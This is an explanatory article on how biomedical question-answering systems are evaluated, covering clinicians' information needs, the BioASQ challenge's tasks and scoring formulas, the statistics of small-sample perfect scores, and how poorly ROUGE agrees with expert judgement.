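# Benchmark scores and clinical usefulness in biomedical question answering

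## Clinicians' questions and the systems built to answer them

A biomedical question-answering (QA) system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer drawn from the medical literature, rather than the list of documents a search engine would return. Developers build many of these systems for clinicians to use at the point of care, that is, while treating a patient. For example, a family doctor may decide that a five-year-old needs the antibiotic flucloxacillin but not remember the dose for that age. This dosing question is one of the examples in *What Would it Take to get Biomedical QA Systems into Practice?* (Kell, Marshall and colleagues, 2021). With the family in the room and a few minutes left in the appointment, the doctor can look up the dose or ask a colleague, but might leave a less pressing question unanswered.

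### How many questions get an answer

Clinicians pursue about half of the questions they have while caring for patients. The main evidence is a systematic review, *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (Del Fiol et al., 2014), which screened 21,710 citations and included 72 studies. In 11 of these studies, researchers briefly interviewed clinicians after each patient visit and collected 7,012 questions in all. The clinicians raised an average of 0.57 questions per patient (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.77). They pursued 51% of the questions and found answers to 78% of those they pursued.

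At those average rates, a doctor who sees 20 patients in a day has about 11 questions, looks into six and answers four or five. The interval is wide, so the number of questions could plausibly be anywhere from eight to 15.

An older study, *Analysis of questions asked by family physicians regarding patient care* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 2000), followed doctors more closely. The researchers visited 103 family doctors in eastern Iowa for two half-days each and collected 1,101 questions. "What is the dose of drug X?" was among the three most common types. The doctors did not immediately pursue 702 of the questions (64%). When they did pursue one, they spent less than two minutes on average, used the books and people within reach, and got an answer 80% of the time. Only two questions led to a formal literature search. Some papers, including *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical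 decision making*, give the 64% as the share of questions "left unanswered", but it is the share that doctors did not immediately pursue.

Counts of clinicians' questions per visit vary widely. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* gives a range of 0.07 to 1.85 per encounter in primary care, while Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues (2006) cite one to six in *Protocol for the Quick Clinical study*, depending on the setting and the method of measurement. The share of questions that clinicians pursue varies less, at roughly a third to a half in most of this work.

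Clinicians in the studies that Del Fiol and colleagues reviewed said they did not look for answers mainly because they lacked time or doubted that a useful answer existed. The first reason is plausible, since Kell and colleagues put the usual search at under three minutes. Answering one question from raw MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of journal articles, takes a clinician about 30 minutes on average, according to an estimate cited in *Text summarization as a decision support aid*. Doctors think they can spare more time than observers record them spending. In *The application of foraging theory to the information searching behaviour*, general practitioners thought they could give a question up to 16 minutes on average (the median was 10), but 59% of those who logged a search used only one source.

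The doubt that an answer exists looks less well founded. *Clinical questions in primary care* found that pre-appraised evidence, meaning summaries whose writers have already judged the underlying studies, could answer most of the questions collected from two practices. Two practices is a small sample, and the researchers reworded each question before searching. So answers usually exist, but a doctor could not necessarily have found them in two minutes.

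### What clinicians consult now

Before AI tools, physicians preferred colleagues as their first source, according to *Examining the role of MEDLINE as a patient care information resource*. Kell and colleagues add that time pressure pushed many toward Google, which does not rank pages by the quality of their evidence. In *Point-of-care knowledge-based resource needs of clinicians*, Ellsworth, Homan and colleagues (2015) surveyed staff at one large academic medical center and found that they did most of their searching in synthesized sources, very soon after seeing the patient.

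Del Fiol and colleagues described this picture as fairly stable over time, but it has since changed fast. On October 15, 2026, JAMA published Patel, Finlayson and colleagues' study of OpenEvidence, a US platform that answers clinicians' questions and cites its sources. The platform's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Over that period, 952,008 verified US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, sent about 271 million questions, according to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the paper, *When the answer will be there* (2026). About a third of the physicians' questions were on treatment and management, and only about 14% on diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields unfamiliar to them, where a wrong answer is hardest to spot. Questions outside the clinician's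 own field ranged from 35% of the total in one specialty to 88% in emergency medicine.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The paper measures only use and has no data on whether the answers were right or patients did better.

Surveys of physicians put AI adoption anywhere from 63% to 92%, mostly because they ask different people different questions. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), with 1,692 US respondents in January and February, reports a headline figure of 81%, but this covers "awareness or use" and includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The share who had brought at least one AI application into their practice was 72%. The share who used AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care is more relevant to QA systems. It rose from 13% in 2024 to 39%, and this was the most common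 use.

Doximity's *State of AI in Medicine 2026* (2026) is consistent with this. Literature search was the most common use of AI, reported by 35% of physicians, up from 22% in spring 2025, and 63% used AI in practice for any purpose. Doximity surveyed its own members and offers doctors AI search tools, so the percentages are less trustworthy than the trend. The 92% comes from a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, reported in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*. ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, was the most common tool in that survey.

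According to Stanford Medicine (2026), these doctors often bypass the hospital IT staff who would traditionally have vetted the tools they use.

### From question to answer

Older search tools returned documents for the clinician to read. With Quick Clinical, an Australian system for general practitioners, the doctor chose a filter such as diagnosis or treatment and entered up to four keywords. Coiera and colleagues describe a 32-year-old woman with negative tests who is having her fourth episode of pelvic pain in six months. Her doctor might choose the filter for causes, enter "pelvic pain", "pathology" and "psychosocial", and then read through the results from guidelines, a drug database and PubMed.

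A QA system does the reading for the clinician. Nearly all current systems use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that writes answers in ordinary language. The first step is retrieval, in which the system scores the passages in its collection by how well they match the question and keeps the best few. Some scoring methods count shared words, while others convert the question and each passage into a list of numbers that represents meaning, so that a question about kidney failure can match a passage about renal impairment. The system then passes the question and the chosen passages to the LLM, which writes an answer, often with a reference beside each claim.

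Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. OpenEvidence uses it with curated sources, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) explain in *OpenEvidence* that users can type a question alone or the details of a patient's case. They also note that the company's chief executive prefers to call the product a search engine, since every answer comes with sources.

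Either step can go wrong. For the child who needs flucloxacillin, retrieval might find a page that gives only adult doses. Or it might find the right table, but the LLM might read the wrong row, or ignore the table and give a dose it learned in training. Each of these errors produces a fluent sentence with a dose in it, and a citation does not prove that the cited page contains that dose. Someone who checks only the final answer cannot tell which step failed. BioASQ, a yearly challenge in which teams' systems answer experts' questions from PubMed abstracts, scores retrieval and answering separately.

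Kell and colleagues found that systems from before LLMs typically returned a yes or no, a single fact, a list or a definition, with no justification.

### Why guidelines usually count for more than single studies

A system can retrieve documents that are relevant to a clinician's question but offer weak evidence. Evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing clinical decisions on rigorous research, ranks sources by how likely they are to mislead. Systematic reviews and carefully made clinical guidelines rank highest, followed by single studies, then case reports and expert opinion.

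A single study can mislead partly because of chance. Suppose that 20 teams each test a drug that does nothing, using the usual threshold, under which chance alone produces a "significant" result 5% of the time. On average, one of the 20 trials will appear to show an effect. A QA system that retrieves only that paper will report that the drug works, and its citation will be real. Systematic reviewers would collect all 20 trials and see that 19 found no effect. They also check for other problems with single studies, such as bad design or patients unlike the one being treated. A guideline panel then turns the evidence into a recommendation, which is what a doctor with three minutes to find an answer wants.

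GRADE, a widely used framework, goes beyond ranking studies by type. It rates confidence in a finding based on the type of study, the precision of the results and the likelihood that design flaws biased them. Kell and colleagues argue that treating all studies as equally reliable is likely to make a system much less useful to clinicians. In July 2026 OpenEvidence launched a feature that applies GRADE to the literature behind its answers, Pennic (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*.

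The ranking usually holds, but a guideline can predate an important trial or assume drugs and tests that a given clinic does not have. Someone still has to check the source, and *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* says physicians should do this by confirming what the AI answer cites. This is sound advice, but it takes minutes that physicians were already short of.

### Four levels of testing

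Developers mostly compare QA systems on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers that its experts accept as correct, and a rule for scoring a system's answers against them. Clinical usefulness, by contrast, is the degree to which a system helps clinicians make better or faster decisions in their own practice and ultimately helps patients. Four kinds of test lead from benchmark scores to clinical usefulness, each closer to patients than the last and generally slower and more expensive to run.

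The evaluation that takes the least effort is scoring a system's answers against reference answers. The score can show which of two systems comes closer to the accepted answers on the benchmark's questions, but it does not measure whether clinicians ask such questions or how much harm a given error would do. If the scoring rule counts shared words, an answer that gives a child ten times the right dose may lose credit for only one word.

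In an expert rating, clinicians or other experts grade a system's answers without using the system in their work. Such a rating can show whether informed readers judge the answers correct, complete and safe, but not whether a hurried doctor would type the question well, read the whole answer or act on it. A pediatrician paid to grade a dosing answer will notice that it lacks a warning about kidney disease, but a doctor at the end of a long clinic may not.

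In a user study, a system's intended users work with it while researchers measure what they do, decide or report. Monsalve, Villa and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned physicians to answer open-ended clinical questions with either the AI tool Arkangel AI or traditional search, and compared the speed and validity of their answers. Earlier studies tested plain literature search. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* cites two experiments in which the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50% and from 32% to 46% once participants could search. A user study can show whether people do better with a tool than without it, but when the researchers supply the questions, it doesn't measure what happens on an ordinary working day with real patients.

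Users' reports are weaker evidence than their actions. Coiera and colleagues cite a 2005 review of information-retrieval systems in which about one search in three had a positive effect on decisions. In 19 of the 26 studies behind that figure, the clinicians using the system judged the effect themselves.

The researchers designed their own study as a trial in patient care. They planned to give half of about 200 Australian general practitioners Quick Clinical in their consulting rooms for 12 months, and to compare the two groups' prescriptions using data from the practices' software. They hoped that doctors with the tool would, among other changes, prescribe fewer antibiotics for colds and other upper respiratory infections. They also expected these doctors to prescribe preventer medication at 58.4% or more of asthma consultations, up from about 53%, and calculated that 100 doctors in each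 group would be enough to detect that change. A trial of this kind can show whether having the tool changes care, but not most of the reasons why. Because this one measured only prescriptions, it also could not show whether patients got better.

When the American Medical Association asked 422 physicians to pick the two types of evidence they look for before using an AI tool, 40% chose US clinical trials, second only to peer-reviewed literature at 50%. But trials are slow. Recruitment for the Quick Clinical trial opened in October 2004, the trial began in May 2005, and each doctor's year of use followed. The developers of an LLM-based system may replace the underlying model several times in that span, so the trial's results may apply to a version that doctors no longer use.

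## What a BioASQ score measures

Researchers led from the Demokritos research center in Athens set up BioASQ in 2012 and ran the first competition in 2013. *BioASQ at CLEF2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues) reports that more than 150 teams from 36 countries have since entered at least one of its tasks. In task a, which ended in 2020, systems labeled new PubMed articles with subject headings, and that work helped the US National Library of Medicine automate its own labeling. A "BioASQ score" nearly always means a score on task b, which is question answering. The number in a task's name is the edition, so 13b is the question-answering task of 2025 and 14b that of 2026.

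Nentidis and colleagues, who organize the challenge, write that its datasets "represent the real information needs of biomedical experts" and that the resulting advances are "contributing to the enhancement of healthcare services". They cite rising scores and the automated labeling as evidence of progress, but nothing from a clinic. The web page for BioASQ's 2026 workshop describes the goal more narrowly, as serving "the information needs of biomedical scientists". The organizers did not mainly have clinicians in mind, which matters when a vendor quotes a BioASQ score to a hospital.

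### How one question becomes a score

BioASQ's *Task 14B Guidelines* include a sample question, "Is Rheumatoid Arthritis more common in men or women?" Biomedical experts write the questions and assign each to one of four types. This one is a factoid question, whose exact answer is a single name, number or short phrase. The others are yes/no questions, list questions ("Which are the Raf kinase inhibitors?") and summary questions, which call for a short explanation and have no exact answer.

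The expert then finds PubMed abstracts that answer the question and marks the relevant passages, which BioASQ calls snippets. One snippet for the arthritis question gives a male-to-female ratio of 1:3. Finally, the expert writes the reference answers. The exact answer is "women", and the ideal answer is a sentence to the effect that the disease is more common in women, who also have a more aggressive form and a worse long-term outcome.

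Since its third edition, when it stopped using full articles, BioASQ has counted only titles and abstracts as evidence. The organizers promise that the marked evidence for each question is enough to answer it, so every question in task b can be answered from abstracts. A question about the flucloxacillin dose for a five-year-old would be a poor candidate, because doctors find doses in drug references and guidelines, and abstracts seldom give them for each age.

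On March 18, 2026, the organizers released the first batch of that year's questions. Teams had 24 hours for phase A, in which a system returns up to 10 articles and 10 snippets per question, and phase A+, in which it answers the questions from whatever it has found. The next day the organizers released the articles and snippets chosen by experts, and teams had another 24 hours to answer the same questions in phase B, using these and any other sources. A batch of 80 questions in 24 hours leaves 18 minutes per question, and answering faster does not raise the score.

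BioASQ introduced phase A+ in its twelfth edition, in 2024. Before then it scored answers only in phase B, so older published answer scores come from systems that were given the experts' evidence. A BioASQ score in a brochure is hard to interpret without knowing which phase it comes from.

A system may submit up to five answers to a factoid question, in order of confidence, and up to 100 items for a list question. An ideal answer may run to 200 words. Experts mark each ideal answer out of 5 for precision (keeping to relevant information), recall (including all the important information), repetition and readability. These marks decide the official ranking for ideal answers. The organizers also publish ROUGE, which counts the words or word pairs that an answer shares with the reference answer, but they warn that answers with good ROUGE scores do not always get good marks from the experts.

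An empty answer or a message such as "no answer" gets zero on all four marks. A system therefore earns no credit for reporting that it found no good evidence, although a clinician would often prefer that report to a guess.

### The reference set grows after the teams submit

*Overview of BioASQ Tasks 13b and Synergy13 in CLEF2025* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025) explains that experts now mark enough relevant abstracts before the test to answer each question and rely on the teams to find more, whereas in BioASQ's early years they tried to mark every relevant abstract. After a test, the experts review the submitted articles, snippets and answers and add the correct ones to the reference set. The organizers then recompute the scores. Training questions for the 2025 task, which include the exhaustively marked early ones, had 9.7 reference articles each on average, while the new test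 questions started with about three.

This is a sensible way to divide the work, but scores released before the experts finish are preliminary and can change considerably. Jonker, Almeida and colleagues (2025) complain that such updates made their earlier interpretations of the results misleading.

The other consequence is that scores are hard to interpret when companies test new products on old BioASQ sets. No expert reviews the product's results, so a relevant abstract that no team submitted at the time counts as a mistake, which lowers the score. But anyone who registers can download the old questions and answers, so the LLM inside the product may have seen them in training, which would raise the score. An outsider cannot tell which error is larger.

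### The formulas

BioASQ uses a different measure for each kind of output, and most of them build on precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of returned items that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of correct items that the system returned. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A system with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, although the average of the two is 0.55.

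**Mean average precision (MAP)** is the measure for articles in phase A. It depends on how many relevant articles the system returned and how near the top it put them. For one question, the organizers go down the ranked list and, at each relevant article, calculate the precision of the list up to that point. They add up these values and divide by the number of relevant articles, or by 10 if there are more than 10, because a system may return only 10:

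average precision = (sum of the precision at each rank that holds a relevant article) / min(number of relevant articles, 10)

Suppose an expert has marked three articles as relevant, and a system returns five articles, with relevant ones in first and fourth place. Precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth. The system misses the third relevant article, which contributes 0. Average precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.50, and mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of the average precisions for all questions.

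Suppose the experts review the submissions and decide that the article in second place was also relevant. There are now four relevant articles, and the system has three of them, in first, second and fourth place, so its score rises to (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.69. The score of a rival that returned the two originally marked articles at the same ranks, but not the new one, falls from 0.50 to 0.38, although neither system has changed.

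The organizers calculate F1 for snippets from overlapping characters. If a system marks a 200-character passage and 150 of those characters lie inside a 300-character reference snippet, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.60.

**Mean reciprocal rank (MRR)** is the measure for factoid questions. Each question scores 1 divided by the rank of the first correct answer among the five candidates, or zero if none is correct:

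MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + ... + 1/rₙ) / n

With three questions, if the correct answer comes first for one, third for another and is missing for the third, MRR is (1 + 1/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.44. Allowing five guesses makes some questions easy. On the arthritis question, a system with no medical knowledge could score at least 0.5 by submitting both "men" and "women".

**List F1** is the F1 score of each submitted list, averaged over the list questions. The guidelines give an example of a reference list with three entries: pneumonia, influenza (or its synonym "grippe") and bronchitis. A system that returned pneumonia, grippe, asthma and sinusitis would have two correct items out of four (precision 0.50) and two of the three reference items (recall 0.67), for an F1 of 0.57.

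**Macro F1** is the measure for yes/no questions. The organizers calculate F1 separately for the "yes" and "no" answers and take the mean. Macro F1 replaced plain accuracy in the sixth edition, and the phase A+ tables of BioASQ's *Task 14b* show why. In the second batch of 2026, the reference answer was "yes" to 14 of 21 questions. One system, DS@GT-BioASQ, answered "yes" to all of them, so its accuracy was 67%. Its F1 was 0.80 for "yes" (precision 14/21, recall 1) and zero for "no", so its macro F1 was (0.80 + 0) / 2 = 0.40.

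To rank systems on exact answers overall, the organizers average each system's ranks on the three question types.

### Perfect scores on 17 questions

Task 13b ran from March to May 2025. Teams could develop their systems on 5,389 questions from earlier years, and the test had 340 new questions in four batches of 85. According to Nentidis and colleagues, 46 teams entered 146 systems. Of these teams, 34 took part in phase A, 20 in phase A+ and 26 in phase B. Fifteen teams were groups of students on one course at TU Wien.

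In the preliminary results for batch 2, phase B, 21 systems answered all 17 yes/no questions correctly. OAQA, an older system that once led the challenge and now serves as a baseline, got eight right.

After the experts' review, all 21 systems with perfect scores lost a point, and no system in that batch has more than 16 of 17 in the final tables of BioASQ's *Task 13b*. One reference answer, which all 21 had matched, evidently changed from "yes" to "no", because the systems that answered "yes" to everything dropped from 11 correct answers to 10.

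Batch 1 also had 17 yes/no questions, and there 22 of about 70 systems still have a perfect score after the review. But 17 questions are few. If a system's true accuracy on questions of this kind is p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 17 right is p multiplied by itself 17 times:

- with a true accuracy of 95%, the chance is 0.95¹⁷ = 42%
- with 90%, it is 0.90¹⁷ = 17%
- with 80%, it is 0.80¹⁷ = 2%

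The usual 95% confidence interval for a score of 17 out of 17 starts at the accuracy that would give a perfect score 2.5% of the time, which is 0.025^(1/17) = 0.805. A perfect score is thus compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%, or one wrong answer in five.

Any one system is unlikely to have an accuracy that low, but luck matters more when many systems enter. If 70 systems with a true accuracy of 90% took the test, about 12 of them would get a perfect score on average, and readers couldn't tell from the table that those systems were wrong one time in ten. A perfect score on all 82 yes/no questions in the four batches would be far more convincing, because the interval would start at 96%.

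The review also changed the list scores. In batch 2, the list F1 of a system called dmiip2024 fell from 0.60 in the preliminary table to 0.54 in the final one. Its precision stayed at 0.57 while its recall fell from 0.66 to 0.55, as happens when experts add correct items that the system missed.

Factoid and list questions leave more room for systems to differ than yes/no questions do. Nentidis and colleagues average the best scores from the four 2025 batches and get 0.64 for factoid MRR and 0.57 for list F1 in phase B. (They print the same two figures for phase A+, almost certainly by mistake, since the best list score for that phase in batch 2 was only 0.39 in the preliminary table.) For yes/no questions, the average best score was 0.97 even in phase A+.

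For comparison, the tables for BioASQ's *Task 1b* list a best factoid MRR of 0.31 in the first batch of 2013. The best yes/no accuracy was already 0.92, but accuracy alone does not show whether a system could tell "yes" from "no". The rise in factoid scores is only a rough measure of progress, because the questions are new every year and different experts write some of them.

### What the right evidence is worth

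Phases A+ and B use the same questions, so the gap between a system's two scores roughly shows how much it gains from having the right evidence. The table has preliminary scores for three systems. The scores for the first two are from batch 2 of 2025, and those for DS@GT-BioASQ are from batch 1 of 2026.

| System | Phase | Yes/no macro F1 | Factoid MRR | List F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dmiip2024 | A+ | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
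| dmiip2024 | B | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| UR-IW-5 | A+ | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| UR-IW-5 | B | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| DS@GT-BioASQ | A+ | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| DS@GT-BioASQ | B | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

With the experts' evidence, dmiip2024 went from 13 correct yes/no answers out of 17 to all 17, and its list F1 more than doubled. UR-IW-5, from a team at the University of Regensburg, had a perfect yes/no score even without it, but its factoid and list scores each rose by 0.23 when the evidence was provided. DS@GT-BioASQ, a lighter system built on an open medical model, went from one correct factoid answer out of 23 to six. Its developers' paper, *Retrieval Augmented Biomedical Question Answering with Weak Question Recovery and Neural Reranking* (2026), concludes that the quality of the evidence largely determines the quality of the answers.

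That conclusion is probably right, but the gap somewhat overstates the effect. The experts wrote the reference answers from the same abstracts that systems receive in phase B. A system that uses only those abstracts will tend to name the same drugs or genes as the reference list, while one that reads other papers may name correct ones that the expert overlooked, which count as errors until the experts review them. Teams may also change a system between phases and keep its name.

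In BioASQ's phase B, systems answer questions using evidence selected by experts. Clinicians' questions don't come with such evidence, so the phase A+ score, which is usually lower, is more relevant to anyone choosing a product.

### The 2026 results

Task 14b had 280 new questions in four batches, two of 80 and two of 60. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 teams took part with 151 systems, and that most approaches combined retrieval with LLMs such as GPT-5 variants, Gemini, Claude and Llama. Every task 14b score in the September overview is preliminary because the experts had not finished grading. In the published phase A+ tables, the columns for their marks on ideal answers were still blank.

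The table gives the best score that any system reached in each batch, with phase A+ before the slash and phase B after it.

| Batch | Yes/no questions | Yes/no macro F1 | Factoid MRR | List F1 | Article MAP (phase A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.23 / 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.39 / 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 11 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.21 |
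| 4 | 16 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.58 | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.23 |

The best systems again had perfect yes/no scores in phase B, this time in all four batches. The smallest batch had only 11 yes/no questions, so by the same calculation, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 72%. In 2025, a change to one reference answer eliminated the perfect scores in batch 2, and the same could happen to these scores.

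Each row combines scores from more than one system. In phase A+ of batch 1, only one system answered all 17 yes/no questions correctly, and it had a factoid MRR of 0.10 and a list F1 of 0.14, according to the BioASQ tables. Other systems had the best factoid and list scores. A hospital buys one system, so a row of best scores overstates the performance it could get from any of them.

Retrieval was the weakest part. According to the phase A tables of BioASQ's *Task 14b*, the system with the best MAP in batch 1 found 41% of the reference articles, and about one in eight of the articles it returned was in the reference set. Precision was low partly because systems can return up to ten articles per question. When a question has only three or four reference articles, a system that returns ten can't have a precision much above 0.3 or 0.4. Some of the returned articles outside the reference set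 are probably relevant, and the experts will add those in their review.

The best preliminary MAP in batch 1 fell from 0.42 in 2025 to 0.28 in 2026. Nentidis and colleagues suggest that the general drop in retrieval scores may be related to the 64% of questions that came from experts new to the challenge. They also note that factoid and list scores were mostly lower in phase A+ than in phase B, and conclude that finding the evidence is still a considerable limitation.

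### Synergy: questions without a known answer

In task b, the expert knows the answer before any system receives the question. BioASQ's other question-answering task, Synergy, is for questions that may not have an answer yet. It began in the 2021 edition with questions about COVID-19, and since 2023 experts have been able to ask about any developing biomedical topic.

Synergy has four rounds, two weeks apart. In the first, the experts pose open questions, and each system searches the current version of PubMed and returns articles and snippets. The experts judge these and send the teams their judgments. When a question has enough good material, its expert marks it "ready to answer". Under BioASQ's rules, systems submit exact and ideal answers only for these questions, starting in the second round. The experts also assess these answers, and the teams can use the feedback to improve them in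 the next round.

Systems get no credit for returning an article that the experts have already judged, so each round measures what the systems can add. An expert closes a question when it has a fully satisfactory answer that is unlikely to change, or when it is no longer of interest.

In 2025, four experts asked 74 questions, 47 of them new and 27 still open from the year before. Five teams entered 21 systems. Nentidis and colleagues report that about 47% of the questions (some 35) received at least one ideal answer that the expert who asked considered good enough to serve as a reference answer. They also say that the systems found enough material to answer about 80% of the questions, but their table lists 51 of 74 (69%) as ready to answer in the last round.

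Asking the person who posed the question is a better way to tell whether an answer helps than comparing it with a reference text, so in this respect Synergy is closer to real use than task b. But the 47% is the share of questions that at least one of 21 systems answered satisfactorily at some point in the four rounds. Someone who used a single system would have received a satisfactory answer less often, and the overview doesn't give figures for individual systems.

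In 2026 a much higher share of the experts' questions, 48 of 66 (73%), received at least one satisfactory ideal answer. The questions covered topics from Cushing syndrome to cancer treatment. Seven teams took part with 18 systems, which found enough material for 64 of the questions. Nentidis and colleagues call the task 14b results preliminary but not these, since the Synergy experts grade the answers as the rounds go on.

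Better systems may explain part of the rise from 47% to 73%, but the questions were probably easier too. More than a third of the 2025 questions were left over from the year before, when systems had failed to settle them, compared with only three questions in 2026.

Nentidis and colleagues conclude that current systems "can support biomedical scientists seeking specialized information on developing problems". The results support this for a scientist who can wait the six weeks from the first round to the last and who will read and grade answers from several systems. A family doctor, who typically spends less than three minutes on a question, doesn't have time to do either.

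## Whether automatic scores agree with expert judgement

BioASQ publishes both ROUGE scores and experts' marks for ideal answers, but the marks come some months later. A developer who tests a system between challenges has only ROUGE, so it matters whether ROUGE ranks systems roughly as experts would.

### How ROUGE can reward a wrong answer

ROUGE-2, one of two ROUGE variants that BioASQ publishes, splits the answer and the reference into pairs of neighboring words and calculates precision, recall and F1 from the pairs they share.

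Suppose the reference answer is "drug A is not recommended in children under two". It has nine words and therefore eight pairs. Here are two possible answers:

| Answer | Pairs | Shared pairs | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "drug A is recommended in children under two" | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| "avoid drug A in infants and toddlers" | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

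The wrong answer misses only two of the reference's word pairs, "is not" and "not recommended". The other answer gives the right advice but shares only the pair "drug A" with the reference, so its score is less than a fifth of the wrong answer's.

The other variant, ROUGE-SU4, counts single words as well as pairs with up to four other words between them. It also scores the wrong answer higher, at about 0.83 compared with 0.18 for the right one. In longer texts, an error like this barely lowers the score. An answer that copied a 50-word reference but dropped the word "not" would have a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.97.

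In BioASQ's final tables for phase B of 2025, the best ROUGE-2 F1 in each batch was between 0.25 and 0.33. Even the top systems' answers shared well under half of their word pairs with the experts' reference answers, so a system can gain many places in the ranking by phrasing its answers the way the experts do.

### What the experts mark

The experts give four marks, for recall, precision, readability and repetition. They judge recall and precision rather than calculating them, and a system's result is the mean of the four marks.

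The mean score can hide differences that a clinician would care about. In the third round of Synergy in 2025, a system described in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence of LLMs for Robust Biomedical QA* (Panou, Dimopoulos and colleagues, 2025) scored 4.73 for recall, higher than the winner's 4.61. But it scored lower on precision and readability and came sixth of 13. Someone who cared most about not missing information might have preferred it.

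None of the four marks is specifically for accuracy or safety. If an answer wrongly says "drug A is recommended in children under two", an expert can only penalise it under recall or precision. The sentence is readable and repeats nothing, so if it got full marks for those two qualities and zero for recall and precision, its mean would be 2.5 out of 5. The experts' marks are still a much better guide than ROUGE, because they come from someone who knows the answer and has read the text.

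### One team's ranks

Jonker and colleagues at the University of Aveiro compared how their 2024 runs (a run is one system's answers to one batch) ranked by ROUGE and by the experts' marks. In one batch of phase A+, a small model that they had trained further on BioASQ's questions and answers ranked 2nd by ROUGE F1 but 9th by the experts' marks. In another batch, a run in which a language model condensed the answers of several others ranked 20th by F1 and 3rd by the experts' marks.

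These are the most striking cases, and the team's full tables are less dramatic. They cover 40 runs, five per batch in phases A+ and B. F1 and the experts put 49 of the 80 within-batch pairs of runs (61%) in the same order, compared with about 40 expected by chance.

One team's runs can show that ROUGE sometimes misleads badly, but they are weak evidence of how often it does so in general. The 40 runs share models, prompts and retrieved articles, so they are far from 40 independent tests. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, because many systems have nearly equal marks. A general claim about how often ROUGE misleads would require runs from all participants.

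### All participants, 2013 to 2018

Mollá and Jones (2019), in *Classification Betters Regression in Query-based Multi-document Summarisation Techniques for Question Answering*, compared ROUGE with the mean of the experts' marks for every participant's runs in the 28 batches of the first six years of BioASQ. One of their measures was Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

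The correlation between ROUGE and expert scores was calculated once over all runs together and once using only pairs from the same batch. The same-batch figure is more useful because questions and systems change from year to year, and readers want to know which of two systems did better on the same questions. For ROUGE-2 F1 it was 0.42, so the scores matched the experts' ordering in about 71% of pairs. For ROUGE-2 recall it was −0.01, no better than chance.

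Recall probably agreed so poorly with the experts because a system can raise it by writing more. A 200-word answer picks up more of the reference's word pairs than a 40-word answer, and the recall formula doesn't penalize padding as the experts do. In batch 3 of 2025, for example, the phase B run with the highest ROUGE-2 recall got 4.49 from the experts for completeness but only 3.84 for precision. Mollá and Jones recommended reporting precision or F1 instead of recall.

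ROUGE may agree with expert judgement less well for LLMs than it did for the systems of those six years, because LLMs usually rewrite what they read. Many systems of the time were extractive, building answers from sentences copied out of the snippets, and Mollá and Jones noticed that BioASQ's experts also tended to copy from the snippets when they wrote the references. If both copy from the same place, shared wording is a fair sign of shared content. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) likewise found a moderate correlation between ROUGE and human judgement for extractive systems, although the correlation was weak overall.

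### All participants, 2025

The final tables for 2025 have both kinds of score for each phase B run, so anyone can check. The next table uses Spearman's correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, to compare the order of runs by ROUGE-2 F1 with their order by mean expert mark. (A Kendall correlation of 0.42 usually goes with a Spearman correlation of about 0.6.)

| Batch | Runs | Correlation, all runs | Correlation without runs marked below 3.5 | Experts' rank for the run with the best ROUGE | ROUGE rank of the experts' favorite run |
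|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 45 | 23 |
| 2 | 66 | 0.46 | 0.31 | joint 15 | 24 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.22 | −0.02 | 21 | 2 |
| 4 | 73 | 0.24 | −0.12 | 41 | 57 |

Most of the runs marked below 3.5 have means near 1, apparently because their systems left most ideal answers blank. Both methods give blank answers no credit, which raises the correlation but isn't very informative. Among runs that a buyer might consider, ROUGE scores and expert scores hardly agreed in batches 3 and 4.

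Part of the disagreement comes from noise in the experts' own ranking. In batch 1, the experts' top run had a mean score of 4.42 and the 45th had 4.20. With gaps this small, a second group of experts might well have ranked the runs differently. The low correlations therefore show that a higher ROUGE score is a poor way to pick the better of two decent systems, but they don't prove that ROUGE favors bad answers.

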